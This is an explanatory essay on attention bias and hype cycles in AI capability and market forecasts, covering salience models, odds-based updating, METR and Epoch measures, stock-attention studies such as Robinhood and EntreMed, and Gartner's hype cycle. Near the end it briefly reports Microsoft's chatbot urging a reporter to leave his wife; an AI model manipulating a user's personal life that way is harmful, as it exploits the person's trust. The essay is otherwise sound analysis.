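# Attention bias and hype cycles in forecasts of AI capabilities and markets

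## What it means to give a development too much weight

Attention bias in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) is the tendency to let heavily covered developments change a forecast, share price or policy more than the information in them justifies. A related proposed pattern is the hype cycle, in which expectations for a new technology rise too high, collapse, and then recover as the technology becomes useful. Some AI developments get far more coverage than others, but it is an open question whether forecasters, investors and policymakers give the heavily covered ones too much weight and, if so, how to correct for it.

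Forecasters need a definition of "too much weight" because opinion about AI changes quickly, and a large change does not by itself show a mistake. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, "slop" and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he tried newer ones and described an earthquake in his profession. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and argues that moods about AI have swung since 2021 somewhat independently of technical progress. Karpathy may still have been right to change his mind, since a much better coding model, Claude Opus 4.5, had come out in between.

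Investors have large sums at stake. Wiblin estimates that the industry will spend perhaps $600 billion on AI capital in 2026, and that the data centres would have to bring in about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. Anyone who held AI shares through their fall in 2026 has reason to ask whether media coverage or new information moved the prices. For policymakers, the problem develops more slowly. Laws take a long time to write and amend, so a rule made in response to one vivid incident can remain in force after people have lost interest in the incident.

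### Capabilities and markets

A capability forecast concerns what AI will be able to do, for example whether a model will finish a week-long programming job by a given date. A market forecast concerns revenue, adoption or share prices. The two are only loosely related, but people often treat good news for one as good news for the other. A share price already reflects what buyers expect, so a company's shares can fall even after its sales double if buyers had expected sales to triple.

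Revenue growth can be given too much weight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached $47 billion in annualized revenue (usually one month's sales times twelve) in May 2026. Wiblin takes growth like this as strong evidence that customers get real value from AI, which seems right, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can do whole jobs. When Andon Labs put a system built on Claude in charge of a shop in San Francisco, the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. It is also risky to extrapolate from a short period of growth. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a pace that would multiply it 85-fold in a year, and Wiblin notes that if that pace simply continued, the company's revenue would match the world's current GDP in early 2028.

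### Attention, salience and hype

Attention is how much people look at, search for or read about something. Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings and how easily it comes to mind. The term "salience" comes from the study of vision, where Borji (2018), in *Bottom-up Attention, Models of*, defines it as the way parts of an image or sound appear to stand out from their neighbours.

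Economists have taken the idea over. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, separate attention that a person directs toward a goal, such as looking for car keys in a drawer, from attention that a stimulus captures automatically, such as a red jacket among black tuxedos. They name three sources of salience:

- contrast with the surroundings;
- surprise relative to what a person remembers;
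- prominence, meaning that something is already in plain view or fresh in memory.

A single AI announcement may involve a model that scores far above its rivals and solves a problem mathematicians thought was out of reach, and it may be the top story on every technology site for a week.

Their model makes the resulting error precise. A person values an option by adding up its attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

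V = π₁a₁ + π₂a₂ + …

Here each a is the value of an attribute and each π is the weight that attribute deserves, given the person's goals or the true probabilities. Salience distorts these weights, making them too high for whatever stands out and too low for the rest. A shopper comparing two laptops may fix on the striking design of the more expensive one and neglect its price. This can happen even when the shopper believes nothing false. Bordalo and his co-authors give the example of a remark that a stock looks like early Google, which can lead people into a bad investment even if it is accurate.

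In forecasting, overweighting a piece of news means letting it change a forecast, price or decision by more than its information justifies. Bordalo and colleagues point out that salience often helps, because it lets people react quickly to danger. It causes problems when what stands out is not what is relevant. Experience can also weaken the effect of salience, so a pedestrian who suddenly appears on the pavement rarely distracts a practised driver.

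News coverage is a poor measure of attention because people may not read it. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) therefore measured attention to US shares by how often people searched Google for a company's ticker symbol, such as AAPL for Apple. It compared each week's searches with the median of the previous eight weeks, so that a company did not score highly merely for being famous. This search measure had little correlation with how positive or negative the news was.

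Hype is enthusiasm that runs ahead of the evidence, so it depends on the tone of coverage rather than the amount. A development can receive enormous attention and very little enthusiasm, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did after its release in August 2025. Wiblin recalls that the public considered it a massive flop, although its abilities were in line with the existing trend. That same month, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of software task AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Anyone who cut their forecast sharply because of the GPT-5 coverage may have overweighted bad news, which is as much an error as overweighting good news.

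### How far a forecast should move

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance. News then arrives that is twice as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it is not. The update is easiest to calculate in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The forecaster multiplies these odds by two, the strength of the news, and gets 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%.

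A forecaster who instead jumps to 60% has moved to odds of 1.5, six times the starting odds. That would be correct if the news were six times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, but it gives this news too much weight. A forecaster who moves only to 25% gives the news too little weight, treating it as only 1.33 times as likely when the event is coming.

Repetition can lead a forecaster to give a development too much weight, even if each update would be right for a single report. If the forecaster reads the same story in three outlets and doubles the odds each time, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2 and the forecast rises from 20% to 67%. Two of the three reports were stale news, repeating information already public, and should not have changed the forecast.

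In practice, nobody knows exactly how strong a piece of news is as evidence. The forecaster at 60% might have had other evidence, or might have judged the news more carefully than her critics. Researchers can rarely show that a single forecast gave the news too much weight, so they look for patterns across many cases.

One such pattern is reversal, a later price move that undoes an earlier one. If a share rises only because many people noticed it at once, the rise should fade when they look elsewhere, whereas there is no reason to expect a reversal if the rise reflects real information about the company's future. Da and colleagues use this reasoning in their study of searches. A single reversal is weak evidence that attention caused the rise, since bad news may have arrived in the meantime.

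The other pattern is a forecast error that someone could have predicted from the last change in the forecast. Say an analyst raises her estimate of a company's sales from $10 billion to $14 billion, and sales come in at $12 billion. One miss could be bad luck. But if results usually fall below her new forecast when she has raised it, and above it when she has lowered it, she is overreacting and could improve her forecasts by making smaller revisions. The opposite pattern indicates underreaction. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to professional economic forecasts.

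Both tests need time to pass, and the error test also needs an outcome. This seriously limits their use for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work, because most of the disputed arrival dates are still unresolved. The best available substitute is to compare changes in those forecasts with measured progress.

### Measures that do not depend on coverage

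A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same benchmark to many AI models and compare the results. Eventually models score close to full marks, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Researchers then need a harder benchmark, and its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to put them on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken several of them to work out which are harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, and relates them like this:

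expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch sets the scale of its capability index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but a model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

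The index is calculated only from benchmark scores, so a model's maker, release date, computing power and press coverage do not count towards it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that no measure of AI has intervals like those of a thermometer, where one more degree always means the same amount hotter. A ten-point rise means better performance on the benchmarks, but it need not mean the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

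METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

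People easily misread a two-hour horizon. It refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works alone; models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows the code.

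According to Wiblin, AI time horizons doubled about every seven months until the middle of 2024 and about every four months from then until July 2026. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The growth rate of the horizons appears more dependable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples may also not be equally hard, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much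 easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A bigger concern is that these results may not carry over to other work. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with answers that a computer can check. METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR has also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the sharpest criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. He argues that the gap is growing. The measures are good evidence of whether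 progress on checkable tasks has sped up or slowed down, but much poorer evidence of when AI will replace a research team.

Measurements of AI progress can also attract attention themselves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of METR's chart, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the science on AI's abilities and risks. This attention may well affect how much weight people give to METR's results, though it doesn't change how METR calculates a time horizon.

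### Four views

Researchers and commentators are divided among four broad views of how heavy coverage affects beliefs about AI. The first is that coverage draws in buyers who push share prices above what the information supports, and the prices later fall back. The second is that people expect too much of new technologies too soon, then lose faith before the technologies prove useful. The third is that attention follows real information, and the most covered developments are mostly the ones that ought to change people's minds. The fourth is that people have underestimated AI despite all the coverage, so forecasters who discount the news even further will make their forecasts worse.

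## The case that coverage pushes prices too high

Ordinary investors find it much harder to decide which share to buy than which to sell. Most economic models treat the two decisions as mirror images. In these models, investors with favorable information buy, those with unfavorable information sell, and those with no information do either at random. *All That Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2008) argues that real people don't trade this way, and that the difficulty of choosing what to buy leads them to buy whatever is getting attention.

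### Why attention leads to buying

An American who wants to buy a share has thousands to choose from. She cannot rank them all, so she considers the few she has recently noticed and chooses among them according to her tastes. She may pick one that has just fallen if she likes bargains, or one that has just risen if she likes to follow trends, but she is unlikely to buy a share she has not noticed.

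Investors don't need to search this way when they sell, because they mostly choose among shares they already own. At one brokerage that Barber and Odean studied, the median household held fewer than three different stocks, few enough to consider one by one. Investors can also sell shares they don't own, by borrowing them and buying them back later (short selling), but only 0.29% of those households' positions were short. So when a company reaches the front page, many people who don't own its shares may think of buying them, while only existing owners are likely to think of selling.

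One consequence is that bad news should attract buyers as well as good news. Barber and Odean write down a model in which the purchases and sales of uninformed investors both depend on how surprising the latest news is. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected net buying = m(1 − κ)(y² − φ²)

Here y is the surprise in the company's earnings, φ² is the average of y², and m is the amount of uninformed trading. The term κ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the effect of attention on selling relative to its effect on buying. Because y is squared, a bad result brings in as many buyers as an equally surprising good one. If attention affected selling as much as buying, κ would be 1 and the net buying would disappear.

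This buying does not necessarily make the share too expensive. In the model, the sellers include a dealer who knows how much buying to expect after news of a given size and allows for it when setting the price, so the price is right on average. Coverage pushes prices too high only if professionals fail to foresee the buying or find it too costly or risky to trade against. I think the argument depends mainly on whether either condition holds, and most of the disagreement about the evidence is about this question.

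### Who bought, and when

Barber and Odean had trading records from three US brokerages and from a consultancy that tracked 43 professional money managers, covering various periods between 1991 and 1999. The largest brokerage sample contained 665,533 investors. They measured attention to a share by its trading volume that day compared with its average over the previous year, by the size of its price move the day before, and by whether the Dow Jones News Service mentioned the company. For each group of investors they then calculated an imbalance:

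imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

The table gives the average imbalance by number of trades, in per cent. An imbalance of +29.5% means about 184 purchases for every 100 sales. Momentum managers buy recent winners, and value managers buy shares that look cheap.

| Investors | Lowest-volume 10% of shares | Highest-volume 5% | Shares not in the news | Shares in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
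| Large discount brokerage | −18.2 | +29.5 | +2.7 | +9.4 |
| Large full-service brokerage | −25.3 | +19.3 | −1.8 | +16.2 |
| Small discount brokerage | −20.5 | +17.3 | −0.7 | +6.8 |
| Momentum managers | +14.7 | +6.7 | +12.2 | +13.4 |
| Value managers | +34.6 | +4.8 | +11.0 | +6.4 |
| Diversified managers | +12.5 | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.2 |

Individual investors at all three brokerages tended to buy shares that were heavily traded or in the news, while professionals mostly did the opposite. The prediction about bad news also held up fairly well. Customers of the large discount brokerage had a buy-sell imbalance of +29.4% in shares that had just suffered one of the day's worst falls and +24.0% in those with the best gains, compared with about +2% in shares with an unremarkable day. At the small discount brokerage, whose customers were probably more sophisticated, people bought the big losers but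 were barely more inclined than usual to buy the big winners.

The results are weaker when Barber and Odean count money instead of trades. At the full-service brokerage, the imbalance in the busiest shares drops from +19.3% to +2.0%. The difference matters for prices because one large sale can offset many small purchases. News was also the least informative of their three measures, probably because their database counted a routine press release the same as a front-page story.

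Disagreement, rather than attention, could explain why individuals are net buyers after a big event. The event may make people disagree more about a share, and any optimist can buy it, but pessimists can sell only if they already own it. To separate the two explanations, Barber and Odean looked only at trades in shares that the investor already held, where a pessimist is free to sell. People mostly sell such shares, so the imbalances are negative, but at the large discount brokerage they rose from −54.2% for the quietest shares to −25.0% for the busiest. The pattern was also much the same for companies with traded options, which give pessimists another way to bet on a fall. Disagreement may contribute to the net buying, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

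### Searches and share prices

Barber and Odean mainly studied who trades, and largely left the effect on prices to others. Da and colleagues studied that effect using their measure of abnormal Google searches for a company's ticker symbol. Their sample was the 3,606 companies that were in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest US companies, at some point between January 2004 and June 2008. Google gave no usable figure for over two-fifths of the weekly observations because too few people had searched.

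The people searching seem to have been mostly small investors, and not especially well-informed ones. When searches for a share rose by 1%, individuals' orders rose by about 0.26% at Madoff Securities, but by only 0.09% at the main exchanges. Madoff Securities paid brokers to send it orders, and tended to receive those of less informed customers.

A one-standard-deviation rise in searches, roughly a typical-sized change, preceded an extra return of 0.187% the next week and 0.149% the week after. The effect was gone by the fourth week. From the fifth week to the end of the year, the shares lost 0.289%, most of what they had gained. Da and his co-authors take this as support for the attention account.

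I would not rely heavily on this reversal. Its t-statistic is 1.69, a little short of the usual threshold of about 2, and other researchers have since called the evidence for it not robust. Da and colleagues argue that a sample of under five years contains few independent year-long periods, and that the reversal is significant among the smaller half of their companies. The initial rise also appears only in that half. The effect is modest, at 0.336% over two weeks, or about $34 on a $10,000 holding, and trading costs could easily absorb it.

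They did address the objection that people look up a company because it has just launched a good product. If so, searches for the product should predict the share price at least as well as searches for the ticker symbol. When they added searches for each company's main product to the analysis, these had almost no effect, while ticker searches still predicted a rise.

The figures were much larger for newly listed shares. Da and colleagues examined 185 companies that went public in the United States between 2004 and 2007. Shares gained an average of 10.90% on their first day if searches for the company's name had risen little in the week before listing, and 16.98% if searches had risen a lot. Over the following year, shares with both a surge in searches and a big first-day gain lagged behind comparable companies, but those with only the big first-day gain did not.

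Investors may search more for a company because they expect its shares to jump. Da and his co-authors controlled for this using professional forecasts of first-day performance, and their result hardly changed. Newly listed shares are also difficult to sell short, so pessimists can do little to restrain the price.

### Robinhood

The strongest evidence I know of comes from Robinhood, a commission-free US trading app. Until August 2020 it made public how many of its customers held each share, and a website called Robintrack recorded the figures about once an hour. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses these records from May 2018 onwards. Around half of Robinhood's customers had never invested before. On an average day, ten shares accounted for 35% of net buying by Robinhood customers, compared with 24% for small investors in general.

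Robinhood's app broke down three times in 2020, which showed what trading looked like without its customers. On 2 March it was down for almost the whole trading day while other brokers operated normally. Small investors' share of all trading fell by 0.7 percentage points across the market. In the 50 shares attracting the most attention, it fell by 4.9 points, more than a quarter of its usual level. Trading volume that day was unremarkable for the month, so heavy trading probably didn't cause the breakdown and distort the comparison. Robinhood's customers evidently did a disproportionate amount of their trading in the shares that were attracting attention.

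Robinhood's app was partly responsible. Its "Top Mover" list mixed gains and losses, showing the 20 shares with the day's largest price changes in either direction, while most financial websites list the two separately and give more prominence to the gains. Robinhood's customers bought the big losers about as readily as the big winners, whereas other small investors much preferred the winners.

That could just mean that Robinhood attracts people who like a bargain, so the researchers used a second quirk of the list, which left out any company worth less than $300 million. They compared companies worth slightly more than that with companies that had similar price moves but were worth slightly less. Buying jumped at $300 million, but not when they repeated the test at $250 million, where nothing about the list changed. A company's prospects don't suddenly improve when its value passes $300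 million, so this is good evidence that prominence brings in buyers even when it carries no information.

Each day, Barber and colleagues picked out the 0.5% of shares with the largest percentage increases in Robinhood holders, excluding any with fewer than 100 holders, which gave 4,884 episodes. The shares rose by an average of 14% that day. Over the next 20 trading days, their average abnormal return, measured as the share's return minus the market's with no adjustment for risk, was −4.7%, and nearly two-thirds of the shares did worse than the market.

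The losses were larger when the number of holders rose more sharply. After a one-day rise of at least 10%, the shares lost 1.8% over the following month. After a rise of at least 750%, which happened only 45 times, they lost 19.6%.

Shares often fall back after a sharp rise, whoever has been buying, but after allowing for each share's recent returns, the researchers still found losses of 2.6% to 2.9% within five days. Shares that had dropped overnight before the rush also lost money afterwards, which an ordinary price reversal would not explain. The combined holdings of Robinhood's customers did not do reliably worse than standard benchmarks, so the losses seem to have been concentrated in these episodes.

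Professionals noticed the buying. Short selling was about nine times as heavy in the shares that Robinhood's customers were rushing into as in comparable shares, even after accounting for news and returns. Prices still overshot. In this part of the market, at least, some people apparently foresaw the buying, but too few were able or willing to bet enough against it.

### EntreMed and stale news

In almost any study of this kind, some real information may have arrived along with the attention. The case of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, comes closest to ruling that out. EntreMed was developing two drugs, Angiostatin and Endostatin, that shrank tumours in mice by cutting off their blood supply. On 27 November 1997 *Nature* published results for Endostatin, which *The New York Times* and other newspapers reported. The next day EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25. By Friday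 1 May 1998 they had fallen back to about $12.

That Sunday *The New York Times* ran a front-page article about the drugs. On Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed at $51.81, up 330%, which added $509 million to the company's market value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998). The same report warned that the treatment might not work in people and that a commercial version could be more than a decade away. In *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, EntreMed's finance chief, Nelson Campbell, told the Los Angeles Times that the article had made more people aware of the research but that there were no new scientific findings.

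By the end of the week the price had fallen to $33.25. TIME's *Why Biotech Stocks Are Cheap* noted that the company's 12 million shares had each traded about four times that week, at prices of up to $85, so there may well have been more losers than winners. The excitement also spread to other companies working on similar drugs, including Sugen, whose stock rose 20% in a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote to *The New York Times* to deny having predicted that Judah Folkman, the scientist behind the research, would cure cancer within two years.

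The finance researchers Huberman and Regev made the episode famous in a 2001 case study. The episode is a useful test because the market priced nearly the same information twice. The findings added 28% to the share price when they were new, and a front-page article about them added 330% five months later. It is hard to see how both responses could have been right.

But the price never fell all the way back. It stayed above $30 for three weeks and settled at around $25 in the following months, about twice what it had been before the article. One possibility is that the front page left the shares overpriced for a long time. Another is that investors had given too little attention to the *Nature* results in November, and the article corrected this but also caused an overshoot. In that case, the true value of the news lay somewhere between the reaction in November and the reaction to the article.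 I don't think the share price alone is enough to tell which explanation is right.

The pattern may extend beyond EntreMed. In a 2011 study of many companies, Tetlock measured how stale news was by how closely each new article about a company resembled earlier ones, and found that share prices overreact to stale news.

### Do neglected shares do better?

If coverage makes shares too expensive, heavily covered companies should return less than neglected ones. *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns* (Fang and Peress, 2009) tested this on companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, plus 500 from NASDAQ, between 1993 and 2002. It measured coverage by counting articles in four national newspapers. Shares with no coverage in a given month returned an average of 1.35% the next month, compared with 0.96% for heavily covered shares. After adjusting for standard measures of risk,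 the gap was about 3% a year.

Fang and Peress doubt that their result supports the idea that coverage inflates prices, although it appears to and other writers sometimes treat it that way. If attention had made the covered shares too expensive, those shares should have done badly. Their returns were about normal for their risk, and the gap between covered and neglected shares arose because the neglected ones did unusually well.

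Fang and Peress prefer the economist Robert Merton's 1987 explanation. Few investors know about a neglected company, so those who own it hold more than they would like and want a higher return for carrying that risk. Coverage makes the company better known, and its expected return falls to a normal level without anyone overpaying. Fang and Peress also find that the gap in returns between neglected and covered companies is larger where trading is expensive. They think trading costs help the gap persist by making it unprofitable to close, but do not explain how it arose.

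Later studies make the result look less secure. Oh (2017) used a different news database and found that companies with little coverage still beat those with a lot, but companies with no coverage did not. He suspects that the premium depends on the period. By contrast, Hillert and Ungeheuer (2015), in *Ninety Years of Media Coverage and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, used coverage in *The New York Times* going back to 1924 and found that, after allowing for company size, heavily covered shares beat lightly covered ones by 2.76% a year. They suggest that press scrutiny may improve how companies are run. Since the three studies reached different results, I don't think anyone should choose or avoid a share because of how much coverage it usually gets.

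Changes in coverage are more informative. Hillert and Ungeheuer sorted companies each year by how much their coverage had risen or fallen. Shares with a strong increase beat those with a strong decrease by 10.68% in the same year, then trailed them by 5.04% over the next two. This is consistent with a burst of attention pushing prices up temporarily. But about half of the gain did not reverse, so on these figures it would be about as wrong to treat the whole gain as hype as to treat it all as information. Some of the gain also surely came before the coverage, since newspapers write more about companies that are doing well.

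### Funds built around popular themes

Financial companies can also create products around whatever is getting attention. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that investors can buy and sell like a single share. The early funds tracked the whole market and charged low fees. Many newer ones follow a fashionable theme and charge higher fees. They let someone who has read about a technology invest in it without choosing a company.

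In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (2023), Ben-David, Franzoni, Kim and Moussawi found that these specialized funds lost about 30%, adjusted for risk, over their first five years. High fees do not explain a loss this large. The researchers attribute it to providers launching funds when their themes are already popular and the shares inside them are overpriced.

This evidence adds to the findings on single shares because it covers whole themes over several years. It is directly relevant to anyone considering a new AI fund. It is less informative about AI shares in general, since providers choose when to launch a fund and which shares to include. A fund that opens at the height of enthusiasm can do badly even if people who bought the same shares two years earlier did well.

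### Very large AI companies

Most of these price effects appear in companies far smaller than the ones that dominate AI coverage. In the Google study, prices rose only among the smaller half of the sample. In the Robinhood study, shares in companies worth less than $1 billion fell around 4% after a rush of buying, while those in larger companies showed no pattern. Fang and Peress also found no effect of coverage among the largest companies in their sample.

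Small investors do buy heavily into large companies. In Barber and Odean's records, the buy-sell imbalance in the busiest shares was +28.3% for large companies and +20.8% for small ones. But large companies have much more money on the other side of those trades. If attention made a $2 trillion company 5% too expensive, the excess would be $100 billion, more than the $81 billion that Robinhood's customers held in total. Prices respond to trades rather than to total holdings, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of the scale. Professionals can also bet against a very large company easily and cheaply, which is often not true of a company like EntreMed.

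The main evidence on the other side is from Hillert and Ungeheuer, who report that small and hard-to-trade companies do not drive the two-year reversal they find. This gives some reason to worry that large companies are overpriced after a year in which their coverage has soared. They also estimate that trading costs might wipe out the profit from betting on the reversal, so the mispricing could persist even if professional investors know about it.

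Another common objection is that effects like these shrink once researchers publish them and traders start to exploit them. The premium on neglected shares may have shrunk this way, but the losses after Robinhood users rush into conspicuous shares are larger than almost anything in the earlier literature, and they grew during the pandemic, when many new investors arrived. The size of the effect seems to depend less on the date than on how many inexperienced buyers are in the market and how hard it is to bet against them.

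If a giant chipmaker's or software company's shares rise on a day of heavy AI coverage, I would not assume that the market is overreacting. I would be much more suspicious of a rise in the shares of a small company that has just announced an AI product, a newly listed AI company that many people are looking up, or a new fund with AI in its name. During the dot-com boom, similarly, companies' share prices rose simply because they added ".com" to their names.

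The attention argument also cannot explain a sudden plunge, such as the fall in AI shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, because it predicts extra buying whether the news is good or bad. It is mainly about amateur investors, and leaves open whether professionals also give too much weight to what they read or use their attention to find real information.

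Most of these studies could not have detected overpricing that affected nearly every large technology company at once. They compare some shares with others, or with the market as a whole, over periods from a few days to a few years. If enthusiasm for AI had raised the price of nearly all these companies, the market average would have risen too, and each company's abnormal return would look unremarkable. The absence of an effect among large companies is therefore good evidence that a burst of coverage does not make one large company too expensive relative to the rest, but very weak evidence about whether they are all too expensive.

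## The case that expectations for new technologies overshoot

One can also compare what people expected of a technology with what it later did, instead of comparing shares with one another. The hype cycle is the best-known account of how the two relate. Gartner, an American firm that sells technology advice to businesses, has published charts of it since 1995, and many managers and journalists now treat its stages as a normal part of a technology's life.

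### How Gartner places a technology

On each chart, Gartner's analysts mark technologies along a curve that climbs steeply, drops, and then rises gently until it levels off. Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a Chinese summary of its chart for AI agents that comes with a general guide in English, describes five stages:

1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
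2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof that it works as hoped.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early users report poor performance and low returns.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: early users start to benefit, and others learn how to adapt the technology to their needs.
5. Plateau of Productivity: the benefits spread and the technology becomes mainstream.

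Gartner says a technology often takes three to five years to pass through these stages, and some drop out on the way. The firm draws more than 130 charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. Its analysts rely on research, surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients. Gartner calls the result an objective map, but its legal notice describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact. Gartner publishes no formula that outsiders could use to work out where a technology belongs.

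The vertical axis shows expectations, and it has no units. It does not measure how many people use a technology, how much money it earns or how well it performs. Older versions of the chart label the axis "visibility", which is closer to attention. Jackie Fenn, the analyst who devised the chart, and her colleague Mark Raskino explain its shape in their 2008 book *Mastering the Hype Cycle* as two curves added together:

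height = enthusiasm + maturity

The hype cycle curve combines a bell-shaped curve for enthusiasm with a slowly rising S-shaped curve for maturity. Enthusiasm makes up almost all of the curve's height at the peak, and maturity makes up almost all of it on the plateau. Because the two have no common unit, the depth of the trough and the height of the plateau depend on how someone chooses to scale them when drawing the curve.

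Calling the peak "inflated" also assumes that the technology will later fall short of expectations. Whether it will is what a forecaster most wants to know, and Gartner's analysts have to place the technology on the chart before anyone knows.

### Generative AI and AI agents on the charts

In 2025 Gartner put generative AI, the models that produce text, images and code, in the trough of its hype cycle. According to Gartner figures in BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of the people leading AI work thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the peak, where it saw "ambitious projections and speculative promises".

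Agents were still at the peak in 2026. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports a survey in which only 17% of organizations had deployed them, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Generative AI is harder to place because Gartner's separate chart for it covers 30 technologies. Chi-gyu Hwang of Digital Today, drawing on a report in The Register, wrote that none had reached the plateau by May 2026. But applications such as coding assistants were already on the slope, and two months later, in *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI*, Gartner expected assistants and applications to reach the plateau soon.

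In August 2025 BigDATAwire singled out code generation as a use of AI that was running into practical trouble. Much better coding models arrived within months, and Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. A manager who took "trough" as advice to wait would have missed this improvement. The satisfaction survey was decent evidence of the returns companies had earned so far, but little evidence of what the next models would be able to do.

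Gartner also makes testable forecasts, which are more useful than a position on the hype cycle curve. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. Adoption could still be rapid, since a company can cancel several projects and keep the one that works.

### Why promises run ahead of results

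People who develop a new technology need money and staff long before they have much to sell, and a promise about the future is often the only way to get them. In *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) point out that the same thing happens inside organizations, citing research at the Associated Press, where employees found it easier to justify a project and get resources for it if they presented it as an AI project.

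News coverage can make expectations too optimistic even if every developer is honest. Suppose 20 companies are working on a product that will take ten years, and their estimates are spread evenly between 5 and 15 years, so the average is about right. If a reporter quotes the company with the earliest date, that date will on average be about five and a half years away. The public then hears a forecast about four and a half years too optimistic.

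Companies have a reason to match their boldest rival's forecast. An engineer who wants to work on something that will soon change the world may leave a company that predicts it will take ten years for one that predicts five, and an investor may move money for the same reason. The more cautious company can shorten its estimate or accept that it will be harder to hire and raise money.

The weak point in this argument is that audiences can learn to discount promises. An investor who knows she mostly hears the earliest dates can add a few years to them, just as a professional trader can allow for a rush of amateur buyers. Expectations overshoot only if people discount too little. Expectations also direct present effort, as Lewis and colleagues stress, so money raised on an exaggerated claim may pay for research that makes the claim more realistic.

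### ChatGPT and the American press

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) looked for these pressures in the promotion of ChatGPT and its rivals. He studied the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He found that companies presented chatbots as if they knew things, as in OpenAI's invitation to "Ask me anything!", and that the chatbots' eerie behaviour fascinated journalists and users. One widely read article described how Microsoft's chatbot had urged a reporter to leave his wife. Famous people also warned of human extinction or predicted a wonderful future.

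Rivalry was the fourth theme. Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, told the *Times* that Google could not simply let Bing take over from it. Bareis finds that the newspaper used battle language more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai said in an interview that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. This contrast fits the idea that the press selects or sharpens the most dramatic version of events.

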